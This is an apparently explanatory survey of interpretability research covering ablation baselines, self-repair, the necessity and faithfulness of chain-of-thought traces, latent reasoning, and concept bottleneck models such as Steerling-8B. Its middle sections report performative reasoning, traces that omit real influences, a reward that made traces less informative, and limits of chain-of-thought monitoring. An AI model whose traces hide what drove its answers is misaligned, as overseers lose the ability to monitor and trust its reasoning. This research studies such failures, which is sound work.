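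Lowe and colleagues warned that replacing a component's output with zeros can break a system even when the system doesn't depend on the content of that output. For example, if a component outputs 1 for every input and the next module multiplies its other signals by that number, replacing the 1 with 0 wipes out those signals. The component then looks indispensable although it carries no information. Substituting its average output or shuffling its outputs changes nothing. But an average can also be a value the next module has never received, such as 0 when a component outputs −1 and 1 equally often.

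An unnatural value can also hide a component's contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied attention heads, small units that move information between positions in a text. Each head adds its output to a running total. The model divides the final total by its size, S, before calculating the logit of each possible next word. Removing a head often makes the total smaller, and dividing by the smaller size S′ amplifies everything that remains. If the head contributed c to the correct word's logit ℓ and nothing else responds, the logit changes by

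(S/S′ − 1)ℓ − (S/S′)c.

With ℓ = 10, c = 0.15 and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.153 = +0.047, so removing a helpful head raises the correct word's logit. Rushing and Nanda saw this in a small model, Pythia-160M, when they replaced a head's output with zeros. They also found that, on the 2% of words where a head contributed most, replacing its output with zeros shrank the total 100% of the time, compared with 99% for averages and 91% for outputs from other texts.

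The same replacement can also be a mild change for one input and a drastic one for another. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacements on one scale. They asked four language models whether statements were true and paired each true statement with a false version. If h is half the difference between a neuron's outputs on the two versions and m is their midpoint, a replacement value v has the dose

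λ = (v − m)/h.

On the dose scale, a neuron's original value is +1, its value on the partner statement is −1, and the midpoint between them is 0. If a neuron outputs 3 for the true statement and −1 for the false one, setting it to zero is a dose of −0.5. If it outputs 12 and 8, setting it to zero is a dose of −5, far beyond what either statement would produce. Using the partner's value keeps the dose at −1 and changes only what differs between the two statements.

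### When other parts compensate

Even a natural replacement can understate what a component contributes, because later parts of the network may compensate for the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one attention layer at a time with outputs from other prompts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer, and some late layers that normally lowered the answer's logit lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

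Rushing and Nanda found such self-repair after removing single heads, in ordinary text and across several model families. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Normalisation, the division by S, made up for roughly 30% of a head's contribution on average. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

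Ahmad and colleagues argue that the parts that seem to compensate for a removed component were already opposing it before anyone removed it. They model a later neuron's contribution to the verdict as b + γλ, where b and γ are fixed for a given kind of statement and λ is the strength of the earlier neurons' signal. Suppose b is 0.5 and γ is −2. In the intact model, where λ is 1, the later neuron contributes −1.5. When the earlier signal is neutral, λ is 0 and the later neuron contributes +0.5. This change looks like compensation, but the neuron follows the same formula in both cases.

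They tested 81 later directions, mostly single neurons. For 68 of them, γ was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the earlier signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. This is good evidence that much apparent compensation needs no special backup mechanism. It may not apply to all compensation, because they selected directions linked to words for truth and falsity, and the rule held only for doses between −1 and 1. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response they checked, so its importance seems to depend on the task and the method.

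The amount of compensation also differs between models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They removed heads that together contributed 0.5 to the lead of Mary's logit over John's. In a 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, so the lead ended slightly higher than before. In a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family, the lead ended about 0.38 lower than before.

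This is partly because the smaller model normally suppressed the right answer more. Certain heads subtracted about 1.1 from Mary's lead in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one, so the smaller model had more suppression that could be lifted to compensate for a removed head. A removal test on the smaller model would therefore have made equally important heads look useless. Training can also change compensation within a single model. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), the self-repair of one head grew steadily early in fine-tuning and then shifted abruptly.

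When later parts of a system compensate for a component, a removal test still correctly measures how much the system depends on that component, but not how much the component contributes directly. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. To measure the head's direct contribution of 1, one can hold the later parts at their original values during the test.

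### Would a correct value help?

Replacing the component's output with a value known to be correct, sometimes called an oracle, tests whether the component's errors limit the system's performance. If performance improves, the rest of the system can use better information. In *ChipLingo*, however, even correct documents lowered the accuracy of the model trained on chip-design text, so a better retriever would not have helped it.

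If the result does not improve, the test is harder to interpret, because the component may already have been right. A worse result can be a sign that the components share a private code. For example, if a selector signals a review's class with a comma, replacing the comma with the words that people marked as important should confuse the classifier. But unfamiliar input can confuse a classifier even when there is no private code, so this test needs a follow-up that uses only values the system normally produces.

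Retraining without the component shows whether the task requires it. *LangForce*, for example, compares robot models trained with and without instructions. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and results vary between runs, so one retrained system is weak evidence of a small difference. Retraining also can't show what the original system uses, since a new system may learn to get the same information another way.

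### How many inputs are enough?

A component may be essential for a few inputs and irrelevant to the rest. Rushing and Nanda found that attention heads tend to make large contributions on only a small share of words. They therefore focused on the top 2% for each head, since an average over all words would mostly have measured noise.

Suppose a component matters on 1% of inputs, and replacing its output always changes the result on those inputs. The probability that 300 randomly chosen tests include none of them is

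0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. If the replacement changes the result only half the time on those inputs, the chance of seeing no change rises to 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22%. For a component that matters on one input in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 tests to bring the risk of missing every case down to 5%. In general, if n random tests show no change, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate of change is below about 3/n.

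Testing the inputs where the component's output is most unusual or its direct contribution is largest can find rare uses sooner, but the results no longer show how common those uses are. It also helps to measure the change in accuracy and count every changed output. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which compressed language models were about as accurate as the originals because newly wrong answers offset newly right ones.

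### The tests applied to an invented system

Suppose a help desk uses two jointly trained models. A summariser condenses a customer's past emails into one sentence. A sorter reads that sentence and the customer's new message, then chooses one of six departments.

The engineers first check whether the summaries vary. Nearly every customer gets a different one, and a probe can identify the customer's product from the summary 90% of the time, so the summaries do contain some information.

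Next, they give each of 3,000 messages a summary from another customer. The number sorted correctly falls only from 2,640 (88.0%) to 2,622 (87.4%). But the chosen department changes for 60 messages, and 48 of these are among 75 messages that don't mention the problem, such as "Any news on this?" On those 75, the number sorted correctly falls from 54 to 28.

The engineers then retrain the sorter three times without summaries. The new versions get between 26 and 30 of the 75 right, so the summaries are not redundant for these messages.

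Finally, staff write accurate summaries of the 75 messages by hand, and the original sorter gets only 31 right. The style may be unfamiliar to it, or it may have relied on something other than the stated facts. The engineers notice that the summariser starts every sentence with one of six stock phrases. When they swap these phrases between the summariser's own summaries without changing the facts, the sorter changes its choice for 41 of the 75 messages. The summariser is necessary for 2.5% of messages, but it passes much of the information to the sorter in a private code, through its choice of opening phrases.

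## Do a language model's reasoning steps determine its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer a question. The same weights produce both the trace and the answer, but the trace has a separate role, which is to hold intermediate results that the answer depends on.

The model gives an answer y the probability p(y|x, R), where x is the question and R is the trace. Since the model still has access to the question, information can reach the answer without passing through any written step. Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Theater* that developers train standard reasoning models for the outcome, so a trace that contributes nothing to the answer can earn the same reward as one that determines it.

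*MicroLens* (2026) gives an example from the small model Gemma-3-4B-it. The model's written reasoning went through "Australia" to reach the correct answer, "Canberra". But a lens, a method for translating internal states into words, already ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning. Testing whether the model would have answered correctly without the written reasoning requires an intervention.

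### Cutting the trace short

In the early-answer test, a researcher cuts the trace after some step, closes the reasoning block, adds a phrase such as "The final answer is" and records the model's answer. If the model gives the same answer whenever it has at least the first four steps of a ten-step trace, the last six were unnecessary for that answer. If the answer is the same with no steps at all, the whole trace was unnecessary.

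Tamera Lanham and colleagues used this test in 2023, along with others that corrupted or paraphrased the trace. They found that models could reach correct answers even when their stated reasoning was disrupted. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) removed only the last segment of each trace, which cut reasoning tokens by 26.8% and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%.

Boppana and colleagues compared early answers with a probe on the model's internal activations and with a monitor, a second language model used to detect whether the text so far had indicated an answer. All three methods predict the model's final answer from part of its trace. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

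On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the early answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. For example, when asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe gave the same option a probability above 90% from the first step to the last. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

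On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the early answers started much lower and improved gradually, as the monitor did. To compare the two sets, the researchers measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose over the trace. A value of 0 means that additional text helped both equally:

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

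Harder questions reduced performative reasoning in both models, but much of it remained in GPT-OSS. These values partly reflect when a model states its conclusion, because the monitor did not have to name an answer until the text indicated one. The early answers are better evidence of whether the later steps were necessary.

Some signs of deliberation did track real changes. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. Steps that expressed backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others. On a Python question, the model wrote at step 38 that Python 3 behaves differently from Python 2, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

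### The point where the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, ran the early-answer test after every sentence. They used three models and four sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science. Let pᵢ be the probability of the model's leading answer after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise,

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

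If the probability is 0.20 before any reasoning and then 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92 after successive sentences, the boundary is the third sentence. Real traces often have a similar jump. For gpt-oss-20b on a set of 500 competition problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after only 13 to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. The answer hardly changed after that, although the remaining text often still contained hedging and rechecking.

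Scalena and colleagues then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to 5 and counted how often the model kept its original answer:

| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. When the researchers altered the early part, they removed the rest of the trace, so the model had no later steps in which to catch the errors. When they altered the later part, the correct early steps were still there.

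The last figure also shows that the later steps can affect the answer even when they are redundant. Cutting them off left the answer unchanged, but corrupting half of their numbers changed it in 28% of runs.

A probe that detected the boundary could shorten the median trace by up to 55%, depending on the model and task, but stopping early reduced accuracy. On the competition problems, one setting saved 39% of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning tokens but kept only 89% of its full accuracy. A more cautious setting saved 26% and kept 98%. On a set of logic puzzles, stopping early saved just 6% of tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

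Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning had clearly improved the answer, which excluded questions that a model could answer immediately. Their results therefore don't show how often a model writes a trace it doesn't need. This selection may also explain why they found that performative reasoning depended more on the choice of model than on difficulty, while Boppana and colleagues found that it depended on difficulty.

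*CRoS* (2026) reports that a reward meant to make traces more useful made them less informative. The model was rewarded when cutting its trace changed its answer. After this training, 41% of reasoning steps were informative, compared with 52% after training on correct answers alone. A model can earn the reward by leaving useful information out of its trace, because its answer is then closer to a guess and changes more easily.

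### What models can do without a trace

Current models still depend on written reasoning for much of what they can do. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to better reasoning within a single forward pass (the run of the network that produces one token).

However, models can do a growing range of tasks without a trace. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures this range by how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with 50% success without written reasoning. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is probably 15 to 40 minutes, and it is rough because few of the test questions were still too hard for the model. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that models would reach 30 minutes at the end of the decade.

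A newer model may therefore be able to do a task without a trace even if an older model needed one. Researchers have to test whether a trace is necessary for each model and task, or estimate this from limits such as opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps.

### A necessary trace can still omit an influence

If a model can't reach an answer without its trace, the trace can't be just a justification added afterwards. It might seem to follow that the trace will mention whatever mattered. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that it doesn't. They distinguish four levels of necessity, which the table illustrates with a medical diagnosis that depends partly on the patient's age:

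| Level | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The model may be able to make the diagnosis without a trace |
| 1 | The model can't reach the answer without a trace | It has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can take age into account separately |
| 2 | The model can't process the influence separately from the trace | Age subtly changes how the model reasons about the laboratory values |
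| 3.m | The influence takes at least m consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to it | The model has to work through the implications of age over at least m tokens |

Each level includes the requirements of those below it.

To measure an influence, Bürger and colleagues deleted one attribute, such as the patient's sex, from the question. Let p₁₁ be the probability of a correct answer with the attribute present, and p₀₁ the probability with it deleted. The model writes a trace in both cases. The excess fraction is

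R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁,

or zero if deleting the attribute raises accuracy.

Suppose the model is right in 500 of 1,000 attempts with the patient's sex included and 400 of 1,000 without it. Then R = (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2, so sex influenced at least 20% of the correct answers. The true share could be higher, because sex may also have influenced answers that the model would have got right without it. The calculation doesn't show which answers sex influenced. It also assumes that deleting the attribute doesn't lower accuracy for some other reason, for example by making the question look incomplete.

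Traces that include the influences on an answer should mention sex at least as often as sex had an effect. If 10 of the 500 traces with correct answers include sex in the reasoning, the rate is 2%. Dividing this by R gives a score of 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, where 1 would be a pass.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about each patient. The researchers sampled at least 1,000 traces for each version of a question, and another language model judged whether each trace used the patient's sex rather than just repeating it. To establish that the trace was necessary, they required the probability of the correct diagnosis to be below 1% when the model answered immediately.

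Patient sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers that needed a trace, and a clinical attribute recorded as "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence. These percentages come from cases where deleting the attribute lowered accuracy by more than 8 percentage points, so they don't show how much sex matters across all patients. On a second medical dataset, the traces also mentioned the influence of age and sex far too rarely.

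Sex may have affected the answer through the bypass, while the trace served another purpose. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without the attribute and found the point where the model had settled on an answer. They then added the attribute to the question but kept the trace and its internal activations fixed. The direct effect, through the bypass, was only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine attribute.

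Most of the influence therefore passed through the trace, which puts these omissions at level 2 or higher. But the test held the written words and the activations behind them fixed together, so it doesn't show which of the two carried the influence. Sex might have changed which steps the model wrote, or internal states not evident from the words.

So even a necessary trace may not mention everything that affected the answer. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become more reliable at level 3.m when m is large, but they did not test this. Under their method, a model could also get a perfect score by describing every attribute as influential. They studied harmless influences in models with at most 31 billion parameters.

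Omissions also occur when nobody has shown that the trace was necessary. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 models followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, neither the trace nor the answer contained a keyword related to the hint. Keyword matching is crude because it misses paraphrases and can count common words like "source" and "pattern" as acknowledgements.

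### Replacing written steps with vectors

Some models reason in vectors instead of text, which is called latent reasoning. Normally, a model converts the vector from its last layer into probabilities for the next token, picks one token, and uses it as the next input. In latent reasoning, the model uses the vector itself as the next input. After a set number of these steps, often about six, it writes the answer in ordinary text.

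Latent reasoning takes fewer steps than written reasoning. In principle, a vector can also represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written word commits the model to one. The model Coconut starts with written reasoning and gradually replaces its steps with vectors during training. Another model, CODI, learns written and latent reasoning together, and its training brings the internal states of the two closer at a key token.

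The question is still available during latent reasoning, so the model can bypass the vectors. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested this by giving models the reasoning they had produced for a different question. They compared Coconut-style reasoning with written reasoning on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model | Written reasoning: own | Written reasoning: swapped | Latent reasoning: own | Latent reasoning: swapped |
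|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

Swapping the written reasoning greatly reduced accuracy, while swapping the vectors had little effect. Swapping the vectors still changed between 8% and 23% of individual answers, so the model did not completely ignore them, but these changes mostly cancelled out in the average.

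Zhang and colleagues suggest that latent training encourages shortcuts, such as favouring answer positions that were often correct in the training data. The vectors may also have been of little use in the test, since the models had learned latent reasoning on logic puzzles but were tested on general knowledge.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested Coconut and CODI on tasks the models had trained for. On two sets of logic problems, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no latent steps as with all six. Models with written reasoning needed 47 to 98% of their steps.

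This was surprising because latent reasoning had seemed to help on these problems. On one set, a small Coconut model scored 98.0%, compared with 76.0% for a model trained to answer immediately. But the Coconut model had also been trained on worked solutions, and the other model had not. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained single models to answer in three ways: immediately, after written reasoning, and after latent reasoning. In these models, latent reasoning had no advantage over immediate answers on either set. Training on worked solutions had apparently improved the model's weights, and the vectors added nothing when it answered.

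### Does the content matter, or only the presence?

Removing the vectors can cause a large loss even when their content is irrelevant. *CALR* (2026) compares two systems whose latent steps represent images of written reasoning. One uses continuous vectors, and the other uses codes from a fixed set:

| Latent steps | Original | From another problem | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous vectors | 43% | 42% | 1% |
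| Discrete codes | 53% | about 53% | 51% |

The second system bypassed its codes and relied on the question, and its accuracy fell to 1% when it could not see the question while answering. The first system needed its vectors, but vectors from any problem worked. They served as a signal to produce an answer and carried no reasoning specific to the problem. A test that only removed the vectors would have suggested that they did carry such reasoning.

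*Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (Lu, Li and Bian, 2026) found a similar pattern in LatentChem, a chemistry model that describes molecules and proposes improvements to them. When given reasoning vectors from another molecule, the model kept 94.5 to 103.3% of its scores on six improvement tasks and almost all of its description score. Removing the vectors lowered its scores on six of the seven tasks, including description, where the score fell by more than half.

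Much of the drop in description scores came from a change of format. With the vectors, the model put its description in the final answer, which averaged 123 words. Without them, it wrote numbered steps before a final answer of 17 words. The total length hardly changed, but the scoring counted only the final answer. A second language model that read the complete responses found no clear difference in chemical correctness.

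Lu and colleagues compare the vectors to a soft prompt, a fixed set of vectors that steers a model the same way for every input. A fixed set averaged from 40 other molecules kept 96.7 to 101.6% of the original scores. LatentChem also uses its latent steps to update a separate representation of the molecule, which could have carried the missing information. But on descriptions, the fixed set worked about as well without those updates.

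Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a model use its vectors either. In *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026), it raised a chess model's share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. Replacing the model's vectors with noise or one fixed vector made no detectable difference, before or after training. Removing them hurt performance slightly. Setting them to zero reduced legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it, but this seems to be because the input was unfamiliar to the model. Kshirsagar concludes that the improvement is stored mainly in the weights.

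### Why visual models bypass their latent steps

In latent visual reasoning, a model produces vectors that are supposed to act as mental images. For example, it might produce vectors that represent an enlarged part of a photograph before it answers a question about that part.

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four such models. They replaced the vectors with zeros, random noise or vectors from an unrelated image, or skipped them. For every model and benchmark in the main comparison, at least one of these changes left accuracy within 2 percentage points of normal. Some of the other changes lowered accuracy, probably because such inputs were new to the models. Even vectors computed from the correct image region did not consistently improve accuracy.

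Viveiros and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. The extra image is usually a crop of the original, so the model can already see everything in it. To confirm this, they trained one model with crops and another with meaningless placeholders, and both were 79% accurate. They then hid the relevant region of the original image, so only the vectors contained it. Accuracy was 75% with the correct vectors and about 60% with uninformative ones.

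They also built a task with shapes like Tetris pieces. The model had to work out how one shape had been rotated and apply the same rotation to another. The extra image demonstrated the rotation, which is harder to recover from the original picture than a crop is. With four options to choose from, the results were:

| Source of the vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Computed from the correct extra image | 86% |
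| Produced by the model itself | 33% |
| Computed from a random extra image | 30% |
| Random noise | 26% |
| Zeros | 25% |

The model had learned to use informative vectors but not to produce them. Its own vectors were nearly identical from one problem to the next, with an average similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. Better training data made the model depend on its latent steps, which exposed this second failure that the bypass had hidden.

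Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, also found that visual models produced very similar vectors for different inputs. When they set all the vectors in the model Monet to one fixed value, its scores on three benchmarks changed by +0.5, −1.0 and −0.7 points. They then replaced the extra images in Monet's training data with written descriptions, and a model trained on this data beat Monet by 4.0 and 4.9 points on two benchmarks.

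### Where latent steps carry results

The best evidence that latent steps can matter in language models comes from arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues found that Coconut could solve a graph task without its vectors, but when they removed the vectors on arithmetic word problems, Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) also reports a sharp drop in performance after removing early vectors.

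Removing the vectors doesn't by itself show that their content matters, as the chemistry model illustrates. Aswal and colleagues therefore also gave each model a different problem and restored the vectors from the original one. On arithmetic, restoring all the vectors moved the output of Coconut and CODI back towards the original answer more than restoring any other part they tested, so those vectors did carry information about the particular problem. On the graph task, restoring them had no such effect.

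The vectors can also be readable. In one problem from Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests, someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The words closest to Coconut's vectors included the two subtotals, 30 and 40, and the answer, 70. When the models solved arithmetic problems correctly, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could recover a complete correct solution from the vectors up to 65 to 93% of the time, depending on the model.

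However, a model may learn to use its vectors without needing to. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models to answer immediately, after latent reasoning, and after written reasoning, latent reasoning on arithmetic scored between 2.4 points lower and 5.9 points higher than answering immediately. Written reasoning scored 3.5 to 29.3 points higher than latent reasoning.

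## Can a model be built with a readable part that carries the prediction?

A chain of thought leaves the question available to the rest of the model, so information can get around the written steps. A concept bottleneck model closes that route. One network looks at an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and gives a value to each item on a list of named concepts, such as "yellow belly" or "hooked bill". A second network sees only those values and predicts the species. In symbols,

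ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ),

where x is the input, ĉ is the list of concept values and ŷ is the prediction. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020.

In a concept bottleneck model, the training data give the correct concepts for each image, so the first network has its own target. A user can read the concept values, correct a wrong one and get a new prediction. Selective rationalisation also limits what a classifier sees, but its selector has no labels of its own.

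### Why designers add a second path

The list of concepts is usually incomplete. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the cost by shortening the lists for two sets of photographs. They kept 22 of 112 concepts for 200 bird species, and 9 of 85 for 50 kinds of animal:

| What the final classifier uses | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
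| Correct concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Predicted concepts | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Predicted concepts and a residual | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| No concepts (ordinary network) | 64.8% | 92.5% |

Even with perfect concept values, the classifier identified only 76.2% of the animals, because it can't separate two animals that share all nine values. Designers therefore add a residual, a set of unlabelled numbers that the first network also passes to the second. With 20 such numbers, the model in this experiment was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network.

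The residual also lets information bypass the bottleneck. The prediction loss doesn't favor named concepts over unnamed numbers, so a large enough residual can carry all the information used for the prediction. When this happens, the concept values may still be accurate, since they have their own loss, but they no longer affect the prediction.

### Bypass and leakage

In that case the residual is a bypass, and the second network ignores the concepts. Leakage is a different failure, in which the second network uses the concept values but they carry information that their names don't cover. Suppose two species have equally yellow bellies, and the model gives "yellow belly" a value of 0.91 for one and 0.93 for the other. The second network can learn to tell the species apart by the second decimal place, so the value encodes species as well as belly color. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language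 Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender.

Rounding every value to 0 or 1 limits each concept to one bit. This removes most of the room to encode extra information, though a model could still output a false value as a signal if the gain in prediction outweighed the penalty for the error.

Replacing one part of the bottleneck at a time can distinguish the two failures:

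| Replacement | If the residual carries the prediction | If the concept values carry a private code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct concept values | Little change | Accuracy may fall, because the code is lost |
| Concept values from another input | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Residual from another input | Accuracy falls | Little change if the code holds all that is needed |

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) uses tests of this kind, including one that inserts arbitrary residual values. It also explains why the results depend on the concept list. If the listed concepts carry almost no information about the answer, a good model should ignore them, and its accuracy should drop to near chance when the residual is random. A weak response to corrected concepts is therefore a fault only if the concepts could have helped predict the answer.

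### When corrections stop working

The correct values of the 22 bird concepts were enough on their own to identify species with 84.9% accuracy. Marcou and colleagues replaced a growing share of the model's predicted concepts with correct ones and measured how often it then named the right species. Accuracy rose as they corrected more concepts when the residual had 20 numbers, but hardly changed when it had 500. Both versions predicted the concepts about equally well, so measuring concept accuracy would not have revealed that the version with the larger residual relied less on the concepts.

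The researchers fixed this by adding a loss that penalised the model during training if it named the wrong species even when given the correct concepts. With this loss, the model responded strongly to corrections at both residual sizes. The version with 20 residual numbers exceeded 90% accuracy when every concept was correct. The correct concepts alone could not achieve this, so the model was combining them with information from the residual.

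Their model also addresses a subtler problem. A residual often contains traces of the listed concepts, and these go out of date when a user makes a correction. If the model misses a bird's yellow belly, its residual may also reflect a bird without one, and correcting the concept leaves that part of the residual as it was. Marcou and colleagues therefore treat the concepts and the residual as draws from one joint normal distribution, whose covariances the network predicts for each image. For one concept and one residual number, a correction moves the residual by

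(covariance / variance of the concept) × (corrected value − predicted value).

Suppose the concept has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with the residual. The values are logits, so they can be negative. If a user changes the concept from −1 to +2, the residual rises by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

This adjustment was not enough by itself. The model with 500 residual numbers, which did not respond to corrections, used the same joint distribution and lacked only the additional loss. One possible reason, according to Marcou and colleagues, is that concepts and residual may vary together from image to image but have little covariance within the distribution for any one image, in which case a correction barely changes the residual. The number of covariances also grows with the square of the number of variables.

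### Other ways to keep the concepts in use

An independence penalty takes the opposite approach and discourages the residual from containing anything related to the concepts, so that correcting a concept doesn't leave outdated information in the residual. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* warns that when the concepts are weak and incomplete, the penalty can stop the residual from representing information the task needs.

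Many such penalties also detect only linear relationships. If a concept takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, it has zero covariance with its square, even though it completely determines that square.

Another method feeds the second network the correct concepts during training instead of the predicted ones. Correct labels can't carry a private code, so the second network can't learn to use one. But a network trained only on correct concepts may perform poorly when the first network makes mistakes. A third method drops the residual at random during training, so that the model has to learn to predict without it.

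### How Steerling-8B divides its hidden state

Steerling-8B combines these last three methods in a language model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs, the company that developed it, also offers the model through its own product. The results below come from Guide Labs unless another source is named.

The model writes by filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64. For each token, a transformer (the standard language-model architecture) produces a hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would pass h straight to the layer that scores possible tokens. Steerling-8B first divides it into three parts:

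h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 known concepts, which have names and labels in the training data. The second part, u, is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 further concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The scoring layer is linear, so each token's logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε.

Language models did most of the labelling of the known concepts, although Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) calls them a human-labelled library. According to Madsen and colleagues, one model tagged samples of text, software grouped nearly 14 million tags into clusters, and another model named the clusters. A smaller trained model then labelled the whole training corpus.

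For a sample of 34 concepts, people read words typical of each concept and rated how well different names fitted them, without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This is good evidence that the names are sensible, but it doesn't show how the trained model uses the concepts.

Four losses affect the division. The language-modelling loss penalises wrong predictions of the masked tokens. The concept loss penalises wrong predictions of which known concepts a passage contains. The concept labels apply to whole passages, so the model combines its activations for individual tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once. If three tokens have activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, that probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64.

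The reconstruction loss trains the learned concepts to match what is left of h after subtracting the correct known concepts. The independence loss penalises linear relationships between the known and learned parts.

Early in training, the model always received the correct known concepts in place of its own predictions of them. Guide Labs lowered the rate of substitution to 50% during the main training run and to zero in a later stage. A smaller experiment, on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, shows why the change had to be slow. Lowering the rate to zero during pretraining left language ability intact, but the concepts matched their names less well when another language model rated the tokens that each concept made more likely. The average rating was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the rate stayed at 50%. The model had apparently begun to use the named concepts for something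 other than what their names describe.

### What the 84% figure includes

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model, reports that over 84% of the contribution to its token predictions comes from the concept module. Madsen and colleagues give 85.1% after pretraining, 87.6% after further training on a mixture with more mathematics and code, and 89.3% after instruction tuning. They define the share as

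(|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |E|),

where K, U and E are the amounts that the known concepts, learned concepts and residual add to the token's logit.

This figure puts the known and learned concepts together, so it can't tell us how much of a prediction comes from concepts that had names during training. Three invented cases show how much it leaves open:

| Known concepts | Learned concepts | Residual | Total logit | Concept share |
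|---|---|---|---|---|
| +7 | +1 | +1 | 9 | 89% |
| +1 | +7 | +1 | 9 | 89% |
| +4 | −4 | +1 | 1 | 89% |

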